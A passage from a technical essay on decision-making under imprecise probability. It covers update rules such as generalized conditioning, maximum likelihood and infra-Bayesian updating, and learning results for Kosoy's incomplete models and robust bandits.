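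A reader of Wyeth's essay offered another reason for mild pessimism. An agent cannot steer the parts of the world it does not understand, so those parts will probably turn out about average, which is much worse than the agent could achieve by steering them. This is a good reason to expect less, but an average outcome is not the worst one, and a Bayesian could express the same expectation with a single distribution. The argument for maximin is much stronger if something in the environment selects against the agent, as Omega does, or if the agent must avoid falling below some level.

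### Suspending judgment

In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni recommends imprecise beliefs but not a general rule of pessimism. He argues that when evidence points in several directions without showing how to weigh them, a single number would be arbitrary. This argument does not depend on limited computation, and he explicitly distinguishes his view from the claim that agents cannot model an environment more complex than themselves. In one of his examples, a campaign to pause AI development might make a catastrophe less likely by giving safety research time to catch up, or more likely by mainly restraining the most careful developers.

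DiGiovanni treats maximality as the natural starting point for choosing with such beliefs. Two options that maximality leaves unranked are not equally good, because a small improvement to one still leaves them unranked. If A paid 10.5 instead of 10, it would still be worth less than B at p = 0.3 and more at p = 0.7. An agent that had been indifferent between the two would now prefer A.

The usual objection to maximality is that it permits too much. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen compares donating to the Against Malaria Foundation with donating to the Make-a-Wish Foundation. Saving lives may affect population growth, and through it natural resources, technology and the risk of extinction. Under some reasonable probability distributions, the malaria charity may therefore be the worse choice in the very long run, and maximality then permits either donation. DiGiovanni replies that the rule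 works well for ordinary goals, since no plausible distribution makes it safer to wander blindly into the road than to use the sidewalk. He attributes this permissiveness to the extremely ambitious goal of improving the whole future, and suggests choosing among the permitted options on other moral grounds, such as a duty to address ongoing atrocities.

Critics also point out that forecasters who give exact probabilities for geopolitical events do better than chance, so a best guess contains information. DiGiovanni accepts this but answers that suspending judgment differs from guessing at random, and that success with such forecasts may not carry over to the distant future. If someone forces you to name a number, you may have good reason to prefer one to another, but it does not follow that you should believe that number or act on it when nobody is forcing you.

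When maximality permits several options, a person can choose among them using other values, but an artificial agent with a single goal may have none. Such an agent could use maximin to decide among those options, since a maximin choice is always one that maximality permits. DiGiovanni raises a similar possibility, asking whether minimax regret or some form of hedging could guide choices that maximality doesn't settle.

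## Updating on evidence

When an agent with a credal set observes something, it has to revise the whole set. Generalized conditioning does this by applying Bayes' rule to each distribution. It drops the outcomes that the observation rules out, rescales the remaining probabilities, and keeps all the resulting distributions. Economists call this method full Bayesian updating.

Suppose the weather agent learns that tomorrow will not be sunny. Its credal set is a triangle whose corners give rain, cloud and sun the probabilities (0.2, 0, 0.8), (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.6, 0, 0.4). After conditioning, the first and third corners make rain certain, and the second gives it a probability of 1/3. The range for the probability of rain therefore rises from 0.2–0.6 to 1/3–1. The gamble that pays 10 for rain and 4 for cloud has a new lower expectation of 10 × 1/3 + 4 × 2/3 = 6.

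The agent's earlier prices imply this number. Consider an agreement to buy the gamble at price x, cancelled if the day is sunny. The new lower expectation is the highest x at which this agreement has a lower expectation of at least zero. At x = 6, the agent gains 4 if it rains, loses 2 if it is cloudy and gains nothing if it is sunny, so the agreement's expectation is 0.8, 0 and 2.4 at the three corners.

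If a credal set contains the correct distribution, generalized conditioning produces a set that contains the correct conditional distribution, so guarantees based on the new set hold. Conditioning is undefined for distributions that give the observed event a probability of zero, and the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves them out.

### Evidence that makes a belief less precise

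The philosopher Roger White described a puzzle about this rule. Someone picks a statement you know nothing about. He paints over a fair coin so that you cannot tell which side is heads, then writes whichever is true, the statement or its negation, on the heads side and the other on the tails side. He tosses the coin, and the statement lands face up.

Let q be the probability that the statement is true. The statement lands face up if it is true and the coin lands heads, or if it is false and the coin lands tails. The probability of this is 1/2 × q + 1/2 × (1 − q) = 1/2. If the statement lands face up, the probability of heads is (1/2 × q)/(1/2) = q. Your credal set contains every q from 0 to 1, so your probability for heads widens from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval. If the negation lands face up, the probability of heads is 1 − q, which also covers the whole interval. This widening is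 called dilation.

White objects that seeing the statement face up seems irrelevant to whether the coin landed heads. But it is irrelevant only if q is exactly 1/2. Someone who thinks the statement is 90% likely to be true should become 90% confident of heads when they see it face up. A person who stays at 1/2 is treating the unknown statement as if its probability were 1/2, and the credal set was meant to avoid that precise guess.

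His other objection relies on the reflection principle, which says that your present degree of belief should match what you expect it to be later. You know that your probability for heads will soon cover the whole interval, so it seems that it should already cover it. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that each distribution in the set obeys the principle, and that the two possible results lead to different credal sets even though the interval for heads is the same. For example, suppose you can buy a pair of bets, one that pays 1 if the coin lands heads and one that pays 1 if the statement is false. If the statement lands face up, exactly one of the bets wins, so the pair is worth 1. If the negation lands face up, either both win or neither does, so the pair has a lower expectation of 0.

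Dilation still matters for choice. Suppose a bet on heads costs 0.4 and pays 1. Before you see the coin, the bet's expectation is 0.1, but afterwards its lower expectation is −0.4, whichever side is up. If you use maximin, you will accept the bet before looking but decline it afterwards, so you would pay up to 0.1 not to look. This can't happen to a Bayesian. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a Bayesian's best choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Bradley and Steele think that part of this result survives for imprecise beliefs.

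### Beliefs that evidence cannot move

Suppose an agent knows that a coin lands heads with a probability of either 3/4 or 1/4 but has no idea which. Its credal set contains every prior from 0 to 1 for the 3/4 hypothesis. Ten heads in a row multiply the odds in favor of this hypothesis by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. But the set contains a prior with odds of 1 to 59,049, which the ten heads raise only to even odds. Every posterior from 0 to 1 comes from some prior in the set, so the range stays the same. Excluding priors of 0 and 1 does not help, because the remaining priors still produce every posterior strictly between 0 and 1.

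This problem is called belief inertia. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) shows that generalized conditioning cannot update without prior information, however strong the data are. Walley did not see this as a problem, since he thought a trivial prior naturally gives a trivial posterior. He also noted that priors close to the widest set can lead to reasonable conclusions. For example, if the range above starts at 0.01 to 0.99, ten heads raise the lower probability to about 0.998.

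Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model is a set of priors that avoids inertia. It assumes that the coin has a fixed but unknown bias and that the tosses are independent. Each prior in the set works like s imaginary earlier tosses, of which a share t were heads. After h heads in n real tosses, such a prior gives the next toss a probability of heads of (h + st)/(n + s). Laplace's rule is the case with s = 2 and t = 1/2. The model fixes s and lets t take any value between 0 and 1, so the probability of heads ranges from

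h/(n + s) to (h + s)/(n + s).

With s = 2, this range is 0 to 1 before the first toss. After 6 heads in 10 tosses it is 6/12 to 8/12, or 0.5 to 0.667, and after 600 heads in 1,000 it is about 0.599 to 0.601. The agent learns because every prior in the set has the weight of only two tosses, so data soon outweigh it. The model excludes priors that would take far more data to outweigh, such as one concentrated tightly around a particular bias. The choice of s determines how quickly the range narrows.

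The model represents ignorance about the next toss but not about every event. With s = 2 and no evidence yet, it gives a probability of at most 1/3 that the first two tosses differ. It also doesn't protect an agent that wrongly assumes the coin has a fixed bias. After the first 63 tosses of the doubling blocks, 21 of which are heads, the model's range for the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.323 to 0.354, but the next 64 tosses are all heads. The range is narrow because it reflects only uncertainty about the value of a fixed bias, and this sequence has no fixed bias.

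### A plan that the agent abandons

Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. A maximin agent values a bet that pays 1 on "blue or yellow" at 2/3, but values the same bet on "red or yellow" at only 1/3, because there may be no yellow marbles. It therefore chooses "blue or yellow".

Someone then draws a marble and tells the agent that it is not yellow. If the probability of blue was b, which may be anything from 0 to 2/3, the probability of red is now (1/3)/(1/3 + b). This lies between 1/3 and 1, so the probability of blue now lies between 0 and 2/3. The agent now prefers to bet on red, although both of its original options would have paid the same if the marble was yellow.

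An agent that does not foresee this change can make trades that are certain to leave it worse off. Suppose it owns a ticket on "red or yellow" and pays 0.2 to exchange it for one on "blue or yellow". If it learns that the marble is not yellow, it pays another 0.2 to change back and ends up 0.4 worse off than if it had kept its first ticket. If the marble is yellow, both tickets win, so it ends up 0.2 worse off.

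The preference changes because the worst case changes. Before the draw, a shortage of blue marbles does not hurt a bet on "blue or yellow", because fewer blue marbles means more yellow ones, which also win. After the agent learns that the marble is not yellow, the worst case for a bet on blue is an urn with no blue marbles.

Preferences are dynamically consistent if, whenever the agent will find one option at least as good as another whatever it learns next, it also finds that option at least as good now. The agent's preferences here are not dynamically consistent, because it prefers "blue or yellow" before the news but will like "red or yellow" at least as much whichever news it gets.

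Ellsberg's two choices show why this is hard to repair. A maximin agent prefers winning on red to winning on blue if yellow pays nothing, but has the opposite preference if yellow pays 1. Once the agent learns that the marble is not yellow, both choices are between winning on red and winning on blue. A rule based only on what the bets can still pay must rank red and blue the same way in both cases, so it fails to preserve one of the original preferences. The agent can keep both only if its ranking depends on what yellow would have paid.

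### Choosing a set to fit the order of learning

In *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2002) restore consistency by changing the agent's initial beliefs so that the credal set is rectangular. This means that if the agent takes the probabilities of what it will learn next from one member of the set, and the conditional probabilities after each possible piece of news from other members, the combined distribution is also in the set.

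Ellsberg's set is not rectangular if the agent will first learn whether the marble is yellow. One member makes yellow impossible, and another makes red certain if the marble is not yellow. Combining these two beliefs gives an urn with only red marbles, which contradicts the known number of red ones. The smallest rectangular set containing Ellsberg's set includes every such combination, so the probability of red ranges from 1/9 to 1. "Blue or yellow" then has a lower expectation of 0, while "red or yellow" still has 1/3. The agent now prefers "red or yellow" beforehand and red after learning that the marble is not yellow. These preferences are consistent, but the agent no longer makes Ellsberg's second choice.

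Epstein and Schneider work through this case with the probability of blue between 1/6 and 1/2, and get the same reversal. They conclude that ambiguity can make dynamic consistency problematic in some settings. The change is necessary because, by their theorem, an agent that satisfies their other axioms is dynamically consistent if and only if its set is rectangular and it updates by generalized conditioning. Those other axioms include maximin at every stage and the requirement that only the possibilities still open affect preference.

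A set is rectangular only for a particular order of learning. Ellsberg's original set is rectangular if the agent will first learn whether the marble is red, because red has probability 1/3 in every member and recombining the members produces nothing new. The agent therefore has to know in advance which questions its observations will answer.

This works well when the agent's beliefs are naturally about the next step. Epstein and Schneider give the example of a quantity that goes up or down by one at each step, where the probability of going up always lies in the same range, say 0.4 to 0.6. Any value in that range may follow any other, so the set is rectangular. If a coin has one fixed bias between 0.4 and 0.6, the set is not rectangular. The smallest rectangular set that contains it lets the bias change from toss to toss, so the agent's range for the next toss stays at 0.4 to 0.6 no matter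 how much data it collects. To learn, the agent would need next-step ranges that narrow with experience.

Epstein and Schneider defend the larger set by distinguishing the probability laws an agent considers possible from the set it uses for choosing, which also reflects how the agent reasons backwards from its future choices. This interpretation is coherent, but we can no longer infer what the agent believes about the urn from the set it uses for choosing.

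### Fixing the payoff outside the event

*Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993) gives a family of update rules. Each rule fixes a default for the payoff the agent would have received if the observed event had not happened. After the event, the agent prefers one bet to another if it would have preferred the first beforehand, with both bets altered to pay the default if the event did not happen.

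If the default is the best possible payoff, and the agent's beliefs can be represented by both a capacity and a credal set, this update rule becomes the maximum likelihood rule. The agent keeps only the distributions that gave the observed event the highest probability, and conditions them on that event. For belief functions, this is also called the Dempster–Shafer rule, which *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* compares with generalized conditioning.

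In Ellsberg's urn, "not yellow" is most probable if all 60 marbles of unknown color are blue, so the maximum likelihood rule gives red a probability of 1/3 and blue 2/3. An agent that bet on "blue or yellow" keeps its plan. But an agent that bet on red over blue when yellow paid nothing switches to blue, because the rule uses the same payoff for yellow in both cases.

Under this rule, a completely ignorant agent also learns too fast. If it has no idea whether a coin lands heads with probability 3/4 or 1/4, a single head makes it certain of 3/4, because the prior that is certain of 3/4 gives that head the highest probability. It stays certain even if the next toss is tails. If it had updated on both tosses at once, it would have remained completely ignorant, because every prior gives them the same probability, 3/16.

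Hill (2022), in *Updating confidence in beliefs*, proposes a rule under which the agent gives up the conditional beliefs in which it has less confidence and keeps the others. Generalized conditioning and the maximum likelihood rule are special cases, and Hill's general rule avoids their problems with complete ignorance. The rule requires the agent to have degrees of confidence in its beliefs, which a single credal set does not provide.

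### Keeping the value of what did not happen

Infra-Bayesian updating replaces the default payoff with the payoff that the agent's own plan would have brought. A set of probability distributions cannot store this information, so the theory adds a number to each distribution. An affine measure consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale factor λ and a constant c, where neither λ nor c is negative. It assigns a gamble f the value

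λ × (expected value of f under μ) + c.

Payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. As with a credal set, the lower expectation of a gamble is the smallest value that any affine measure in the set assigns to it.

An infradistribution is a non-empty, closed and convex set of affine measures that gives a guaranteed payoff of 0 a lower expectation of 0 and a guaranteed payoff of 1 a lower expectation of 1. Lower expectations must also vary continuously with the payoffs. The formal definition includes every element that can be added without changing any lower expectation, even some with negative parts, so that two different infradistributions always give different lower expectations to some gamble. A credal set corresponds to the case where every scale factor λ is 1 and every constant c is 0. In general, doubling a gamble's payoffs need not double its lower expectation, because the constants do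 not depend on the payoffs.

To update on an event E, the agent needs to know what its plan pays outside E, which we call g. The raw update changes each affine measure in two ways. It removes the probability outside E without rescaling the rest, and it adds to the constant the expected payoff from g that this probability would have brought:

(λμ, c) → (λμ restricted to E, c + λ × expected value of g outside E).

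In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe the constant as value that the observation has already determined.

Normalization then restores the values 0 and 1 for certain payoffs. Let m be the raw lower expectation of a payoff of 0 everywhere in E, and let n be that of a payoff of 1 everywhere in E. The agent subtracts m from every constant and divides every measure and constant by n − m. If L is the lower expectation before the update, the lower expectation of f afterwards is

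[L(f in E, g outside) − m] / (n − m).

The agent subtracts the same m and divides by the same n − m for every f, so it ranks the options as it did when it made its plan. If n equals m, nothing the agent can still receive affects its worst case, and the update is undefined, as it is when a Bayesian conditions on an event of probability zero.

The agent that chose "blue or yellow" learned that the marble is not yellow. Both of its options would have paid 1 on yellow, so the constant for each possible urn is the probability of drawing yellow from that urn. The last two columns show the value of winning on red or on blue, including this constant.

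| Blue marbles | Measure on red | Measure on blue | Constant | Win on red | Win on blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 30 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 60 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The lower expectation is 1/3 for red and 2/3 for blue, as before the draw, so the agent keeps its plan. Normalization changes nothing here because m is 0 and n is 1. If yellow had paid nothing, all the constants would be 0, m would be 0 and n would be 1/3. Red would then have a lower expectation of 1 and blue of 0, and the agent would keep the plan it had made for that case, which was to bet on red. Red's lower expectation would be 1 even though red is not certain, because there may be no blue marbles and so a bet on red guarantees as much as a bet on both colours.

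The same method avoids the loss that dilation causes. Suppose you plan to accept the 0.4 bet on heads whichever side of White's coin lands face up, and you then see the statement. Accepting is worth 1/2 × (q − 0.4) in this case and would have been worth 1/2 × (0.6 − q) in the other. The two cases hedge each other, so the sum is 0.1 for every q. You therefore still accept, even though your belief about heads is as imprecise as before.

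### What the update needs to know

*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which Appel and Kosoy published under the names Diffractor and Vanessa, gives an example where the agent's own actions matter. The agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and says "heads" or "tails". In one possible environment, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the other, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says, but if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent assigns no probabilities to the two environments.

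Suppose the coin lands heads. Under generalized conditioning, either answer might earn 0, so the two answers tie under maximin. Under infra-Bayesian updating, the agent's answer depends on what it would have said after tails. The table gives the worst-case value of each combination of answers, before normalization.

| Plan if the coin had landed tails | Say "heads" now | Say "tails" now |
|---|---|---|
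| Say "tails" | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Say "heads" | 0.25 | 0 |

If the agent would have said "tails" after tails, that half of its plan contributes 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Saying "tails" now adds 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second, for totals of 0.5 and 0.75 and a worst case of 0.5. If it would have said "heads" after tails, it should say "heads" now. The agent therefore needs to know what it would have done and earned in a situation that never occurred.

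These payoffs also affect how the agent weighs its hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian agent can have a prior over several infradistributions. When it updates, it multiplies the weight of each one by that hypothesis's n − m, as a Bayesian multiplies by the probability of the evidence, and then rescales the weights. Suppose it gives equal weight to Ellsberg's urn and to an urn known to contain 30 marbles of each color, and learns that the marble is not yellow. For the known urn, n − m is 2/3 whatever yellow would have paid. For Ellsberg's urn, it is 1 if yellow would have paid 1, but only 1/3 if yellow would have paid nothing. The evidence favors Ellsberg's urn by 3 to 2 in the first case and the known urn by 2 to 1 in the second. The weights partly measure how much is still at stake under each hypothesis, so we cannot read them simply as degrees of confidence in that hypothesis.

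Estimating the value of situations that did not occur demands a lot of a bounded agent, which may find them harder to model than the situation it is in. An error in these estimates can change its choice, whereas generalized conditioning does not require them. But the agent can store the values as constants and need not reconsider its entire history at every step. Updating on two events in succession also gives the same result as updating on both at once, as long as the agent's plan stays the same.

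None of these complications arise for a single probability distribution. It is already rectangular, the maximum likelihood rule keeps it, and the infra-Bayesian update reduces to Bayes' rule because the payoffs outside E cancel. As Aryal and colleagues note, this also holds for a weighted mixture of single distributions. For a larger credal set, the infra-Bayesian update matches generalized conditioning if every member assigns the same probability to E and the same expected payoff to the plan outside E.

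The conditional forecasts of Solomonoff's universal mixture M correspond to another special case. The ratio M(x1)/M(x) is the infra-Bayesian lower probability that the next bit is 1 after the string x, if every sequence that does not start with x has zero reward. Statisticians call this way of updating a lower probability the geometric rule. Gong and Meng show that it has the same inertia as generalized conditioning, and that it and Dempster's rule can give opposite results on whether evidence widens or narrows a belief. They attribute such conflicts to the assumptions behind each rule, and conclude that choosing a rule takes judgment.

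### When to let the plan change

An agent can also reasonably keep generalized conditioning and accept that its plans may change. Once it knows that the marble is red or blue, nothing it does can affect what would have happened on yellow, so the fact that a bet on blue would also have won on yellow no longer seems a good reason to choose it. The agent's evidence guarantees that red has a probability of at least 1/3, but blue's probability could be as low as 0.

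An agent that foresees it would change back to red can avoid the certain loss in the ticket example by not paying for the first exchange, so the loss is not a decisive objection. But refusing the exchange leaves the agent with a lower expectation of 1/3, when committing to "blue or yellow" would guarantee an expectation of 2/3.

The conflict also depends on maximin. *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium* (Zierhut, 2019) studies traders who follow maximality, preferring one option to another only if it is better under every distribution. For these traders, generalized conditioning is dynamically consistent. If an option has a higher expected value under every distribution after each possible piece of news, it also has a higher expected value under every distribution beforehand, because the earlier value is an average over the news. These traders do not rank Ellsberg's "blue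 or yellow" and "red or yellow" before or after learning that the marble is not yellow, so they have no preference to reverse. Zierhut finds that the maximum likelihood rule instead prevents dilation.

For a maximin agent, the right choice depends on which guarantee it wants. Suppose it faces many draws from such urns. If it always keeps "blue or yellow", it wins about two thirds of all rounds. If it switches to red whenever the marble is not yellow, it can count on winning only about one third of them. But among the rounds where the marble is not yellow, keeping "blue or yellow" may win none, while switching wins at least about a third. An agent that cares about its total reward over all rounds should keep its plan, while one that cares only about the present case gets a better guarantee by switching to red.

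## Learning from hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Every update rule starts from a given credal set, but a bounded agent often does not know which set fits its environment. It can learn this from experience by treating each credal set as one hypothesis among many. Each hypothesis is a constraint, which is true if the environment satisfies it. A class of these hypotheses can therefore contain a true one without containing a complete description of the environment.

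### Forecasts that converge to a constraint

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) applied this idea to prediction. An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences. One example is the copying rule, which fixes every second bit and lets the others come from any process, even one that reacts to the forecasts. Another is the set of distributions in which each of a sensor's three possible readings has a probability of at least 0.1 at every step. This model is true of any process observed through a sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30% of the time.

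Kosoy proves that for any countable class of incomplete models, under mild technical conditions, there is a forecaster whose forecasts almost surely converge to every model in the class that the environment satisfies. Each model is a set of probability distributions, and convergence means that the distance from the forecast to the nearest member of the set, after conditioning the set on the history, shrinks to zero. Kosoy calls the setting partially realizable, because the environment has to obey some model in the class but may behave adversarially within it.

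The guarantee is weaker than the merging of opinions that a Bayesian gets from a grain of truth. The forecasts approach a set that contains the true distribution, so they may stay wrong about anything the model leaves open. The convergence is also weaker, because Kosoy measures it with the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance instead of the total variation distance. Here, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance compares expected values only for payoffs that depend little on the distant future.

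Suppose a forecaster uses Laplace's rule to predict whether each pair of bits will match. After 98 matching pairs, it gives any particular later pair a probability of 1/100 of not matching, and this probability approaches zero as the matches continue. The forecasts therefore converge to the copying rule in Kosoy's sense. But after those 98 pairs, it gives a probability of only 1/2 that the next 99 pairs will all match, and a probability of zero that every future pair will. Its total variation distance from the copying rule stays at 1. Anyone who applies Kosoy's theorem must choose in advance how quickly later observations lose importance, which determines how far ahead the forecasts become reliable.

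The forecaster works like a prediction market. Imaginary gamblers with limited budgets bet against its forecasts, and a fixed-point theorem ensures that at every step the forecaster can choose a forecast that prevents the gamblers as a group from making a net profit. Because their budgets are limited, no single gambler can make an unlimited profit. For each incomplete model, Kosoy constructs gamblers whose bets are profitable on average if the model is true and the forecast is far from it. If the forecasts kept straying from a true model, these gamblers would make an unlimited profit, which is impossible.

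This theorem does not limit the number of errors along the way, but the bound for Kusum's reflective-oracle predictor does. If the shortest program for the limits on the next bit's probability is 100 bits long, and we ignore a constant, that predictor's forecast misses the permitted interval by more than 0.1 on at most about 3,500 steps in expectation.

### The robust bandit

An agent that has to act needs more than forecasts. In an ordinary bandit problem, each option has one unknown distribution of payoffs. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduced the robust bandit problem, in which each option has an unknown credal set of outcomes. The agent knows the options, the possible outcomes, how its reward depends on both, and the hypothesis class. Each hypothesis in the class assigns a credal set to every option. In Kosoy and Pathak's formulation, an adversary first picks the true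 hypothesis from the class, and each round then has three steps.

1. The agent picks an option.
2. The adversary picks any distribution from the credal set that the true hypothesis assigns to this option.
3. The agent observes a random outcome from this distribution and receives the reward.

The adversary's choices can depend on the whole history. Kosoy uses the adversary to represent whatever is too hard to model, so it need not be a real opponent.

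The value V of a hypothesis is the lower expectation of its maximin option. The agent's regret over T rounds is

T × V − expected total reward,

where V is the value of the true hypothesis. A bound on regret has to hold for everything the adversary could do within the constraint.

In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent sets the traffic lights in a small city. Two roads lead from a residential area, one to a beach and one to a cinema, and a third road crosses both. The agent's reward is minus the total time drivers wait at red lights. Each hypothesis specifies the average number of trips on the crossing road and the average total number of leisure trips. It leaves open how residents divide their leisure trips between the beach and the cinema, which may depend on the weather, the films or the lights.

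Suppose the leisure trips average 0.6 units. Equal lights are green for 30 seconds and red for 30, and lights that favor a road are green for 40 seconds and red for 20. The table shows the total expected wait, in seconds, for two possible volumes of crossing traffic.

| Lights | Crossing trips 0.3 | Crossing trips 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal at both crossings | 9 | 6 |
| Favor leisure drivers at both crossings | 10 | 4.7 |
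| Favor leisure drivers on the beach road and crossing drivers at the cinema road | 7 to 13 | 3.7 to 9.7 |

Among these settings, maximin selects equal lights if the crossing traffic averages 0.3, and lights that favor leisure drivers at both crossings if it averages 0.1. The agent therefore has to learn the volume of crossing traffic, but it doesn't have to predict where the residents will go.

### Why regret is not measured in hindsight

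Theorists who study adversarial environments usually compare an agent with a more demanding benchmark, the best fixed option in hindsight. The true hypothesis's maximin option would have earned at least V per round in expectation, so the best option in hindsight would have earned at least as much. An agent with low hindsight regret therefore also has low regret in a robust bandit, but the reverse need not hold.

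Kosoy accepts the weaker benchmark because, when there are infinitely many options, the stronger one requires the reward to depend on the option in some regular way. Traffic may not meet this requirement. If drivers suddenly change their route when a red light gets slightly longer, an agent can learn little about one setting from the results of a nearby one.

The problem is worse in a robust decision process, where an episode has several steps and each action leads to a credal set of rewards and next states. Appel and Kosoy cite a theorem that, for a family of such processes, hindsight regret must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. For example, suppose an episode consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, and the agent knows only that it will receive a reward between 0 and 1 at the end. The adversary can give a reward of 1 for a single secret combination of choices and 0 for all the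 others. In hindsight, the agent should have entered that combination every time, but it needs about half a million episodes on average to find it. The agent has no regret by the weaker measure, because the adversary could also have given no reward at all, so the value of the true hypothesis is 0.

### Exploiting a harmless environment

Appel and Kosoy point out that if an agent has low regret against every hypothesis in the class, its average reward approaches or exceeds the highest value among *all* the true hypotheses. A benchmark based on the worst case therefore doesn't have to make the agent needlessly cautious when nothing opposes it.

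Suppose that the crossing trips average 0.3 and that residents always go to the beach. The hypothesis that fixes only the averages is true and guarantees a wait of at most 9 seconds. Suppose the class also contains the hypothesis that at least 80% of leisure trips go to the beach, which is also true. This hypothesis guarantees a wait of at most 8.2 seconds with the setting that favors the beach road, so the agent's average wait must eventually be about 8.2 seconds or less. The best setting in the table would reduce the wait to 7 seconds, but the agent can count on this only if the class contains a hypothesis that implies it.

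This also helps Ingrid, who declined all of Omega's bets and so gave up 0.05 per round if Omega was choosing its questions at random. If she plays repeatedly and her class includes the hypothesis that each bet wins half the time, low regret requires her to earn about 0.05 per round whenever that hypothesis is true. If Omega chooses at random for a while and then turns against her, that hypothesis is false, but her regret bound still holds for the wider hypothesis that Omega may do anything. The wider hypothesis has a value of 0 because she can always decline, so her total losses can't exceed the bound.

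### Learning linear constraints

Kosoy proves that for hypotheses made of linear equations, regret grows only in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, up to logarithmic factors. The average regret per round therefore roughly halves each time the number of rounds quadruples.

The equations restrict only the expected outcome, and their coefficients depend linearly on a few unknown numbers, two in the traffic example. In another example, a doctor adjusts a patient's medication every month. The probability of one symptom depends on the dose and one unknown number, while a second symptom is unpredictable. The probability of a third depends on which of the first two are present, with one unknown number for each of the four combinations. The doctor can learn these five numbers without modeling the second symptom.

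Kosoy's algorithm keeps a confidence set of hypotheses compatible with the data so far. It picks the hypothesis with the highest value and plays that hypothesis's maximin option repeatedly, until the average outcome is precise enough to narrow the set substantially. It then removes the hypotheses that do not fit this average and chooses again.

The method works because the true hypothesis almost certainly stays in the confidence set, so the selected hypothesis has at least as high a value as the true one. If the average outcome satisfies the selected hypothesis's equations, the agent has earned at least that value per round, and if not, the agent can eventually rule the hypothesis out. The agent is optimistic when it chooses between hypotheses but assumes the worst about whatever the selected hypothesis leaves open.

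Averages remain informative even if the adversary changes the distribution every round. Each round's expected outcome satisfies the same linear equations, so the average of these expected outcomes does too. The observed average differs from this only by random noise, which shrinks as the rounds accumulate. Kosoy and Pathak add that the agent may never learn the full constraint if the adversary uses only some of the distributions the constraint permits. This is harmless, because the agent doesn't need to learn about behavior that never occurs.

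The regret bound grows with the square of the number of unknown parameters but does not depend on the number of options. It also gets worse if the solutions of the equations barely intersect the set of possible outcomes, because a small error in the equations can then change the worst case a lot. If every hypothesis that could lead the agent to choose a poor option makes clearly wrong predictions about that option, regret grows only logarithmically. In general, square-root growth is the best possible. Kosoy and Pathak show this by noting that ordinary linear bandits, where the hypothesis fixes the expected reward of each option exactly, are a special case. They also describe a version of the problem that an agent can solve in polynomial time.

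The restriction to equations matters because many natural constraints are inequalities, such as a guarantee that an option pays at least 0.6 on average. Kosoy reports that regret bounds are often poor when each hypothesis is an inequality on the expected reward. The agent also needs to observe more than its reward. If it sees only a single-number reward, a linear equation either fixes the expected reward or leaves it completely open. The traffic agent avoids this problem because it counts the trips on each road.

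### How hard a class is to learn

Appel and Kosoy developed a more general theory based on the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary hypotheses. Suppose an agent has an estimate of how its environment behaves. Some hypotheses agree closely with this estimate about the options the agent is likely to choose, so the agent can't tell them apart from the estimate by observation. It should choose an approach that works well whichever of these hypotheses is true. It can worry less about the others, because it will soon learn from the data whether they are better than the estimate. The coefficient is the lowest worst-case expected shortfall the agent can achieve across the hypotheses that are hard to distinguish from its estimate.

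For credal sets, this requires a distance that depends on direction. The distance from a set Ψ to a set Φ is

D(Ψ → Φ) = the largest distance from any member of Ψ to its nearest member in Φ.

Suppose the estimate gives rain a probability of 0.3, while a hypothesis allows anything from 0.2 to 0.6. The distance from the estimate to the hypothesis is zero because the hypothesis allows a probability of 0.3, and no amount of data generated from the estimate could refute it. The distance from the hypothesis to the estimate is positive. Measured by the difference in the probability of rain, it is 0.3, because the hypothesis allows probabilities as high as 0.6. Appel and Kosoy measure the distance between two distributions with the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of their probabilities.

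The agent picks a probability p(a) for each option a. A worst case then consists of a weight w(M) for each hypothesis M, where the weights add up to at most one. Let V(M) be the value of M and let f(a) be the expected reward of option a under the estimate. The coefficient for a tolerance ε is the smallest value, over all choices of p, of the largest value, over all choices of w, of

Σ w(M) × p(a) × [V(M) − f(a)],

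subject to

Σ w(M) × p(a) × D(estimate for a → M's set for a)² ≤ ε².

Both sums run over all hypotheses and options. The weights replace a sharp cutoff between close and distant hypotheses. A hypothesis whose average squared distance from the estimate is 2ε² can still have a weight of 1/2, so half of its shortfall counts. The coefficient of a class is the largest coefficient over all estimates.

The agent obtains its estimate from another prediction market, with one bettor for each hypothesis. An estimate can be close to a true hypothesis and still not be useful. For example, if the true hypothesis is that an option pays at least 0.7, and the option pays 0.8, an estimate of 0.9 never violates the hypothesis but is always too high. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor who profits whenever the estimates are too high.

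If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to ε and the class is finite, regret grows roughly with the square root of T. The estimation error depends only on the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. With a million hypotheses, there is a 99.9% chance that the estimates' total squared distance from any given true hypothesis never exceeds about 21, however many rounds the agent plays.

The lower bounds on regret do not match the upper bounds. The table shows the gap, leaving out logarithmic factors and the difficulty of estimation.

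| Coefficient shrinks like | Some algorithm's regret is at most of order | Every algorithm's regret is at least of order |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | The result does not apply |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

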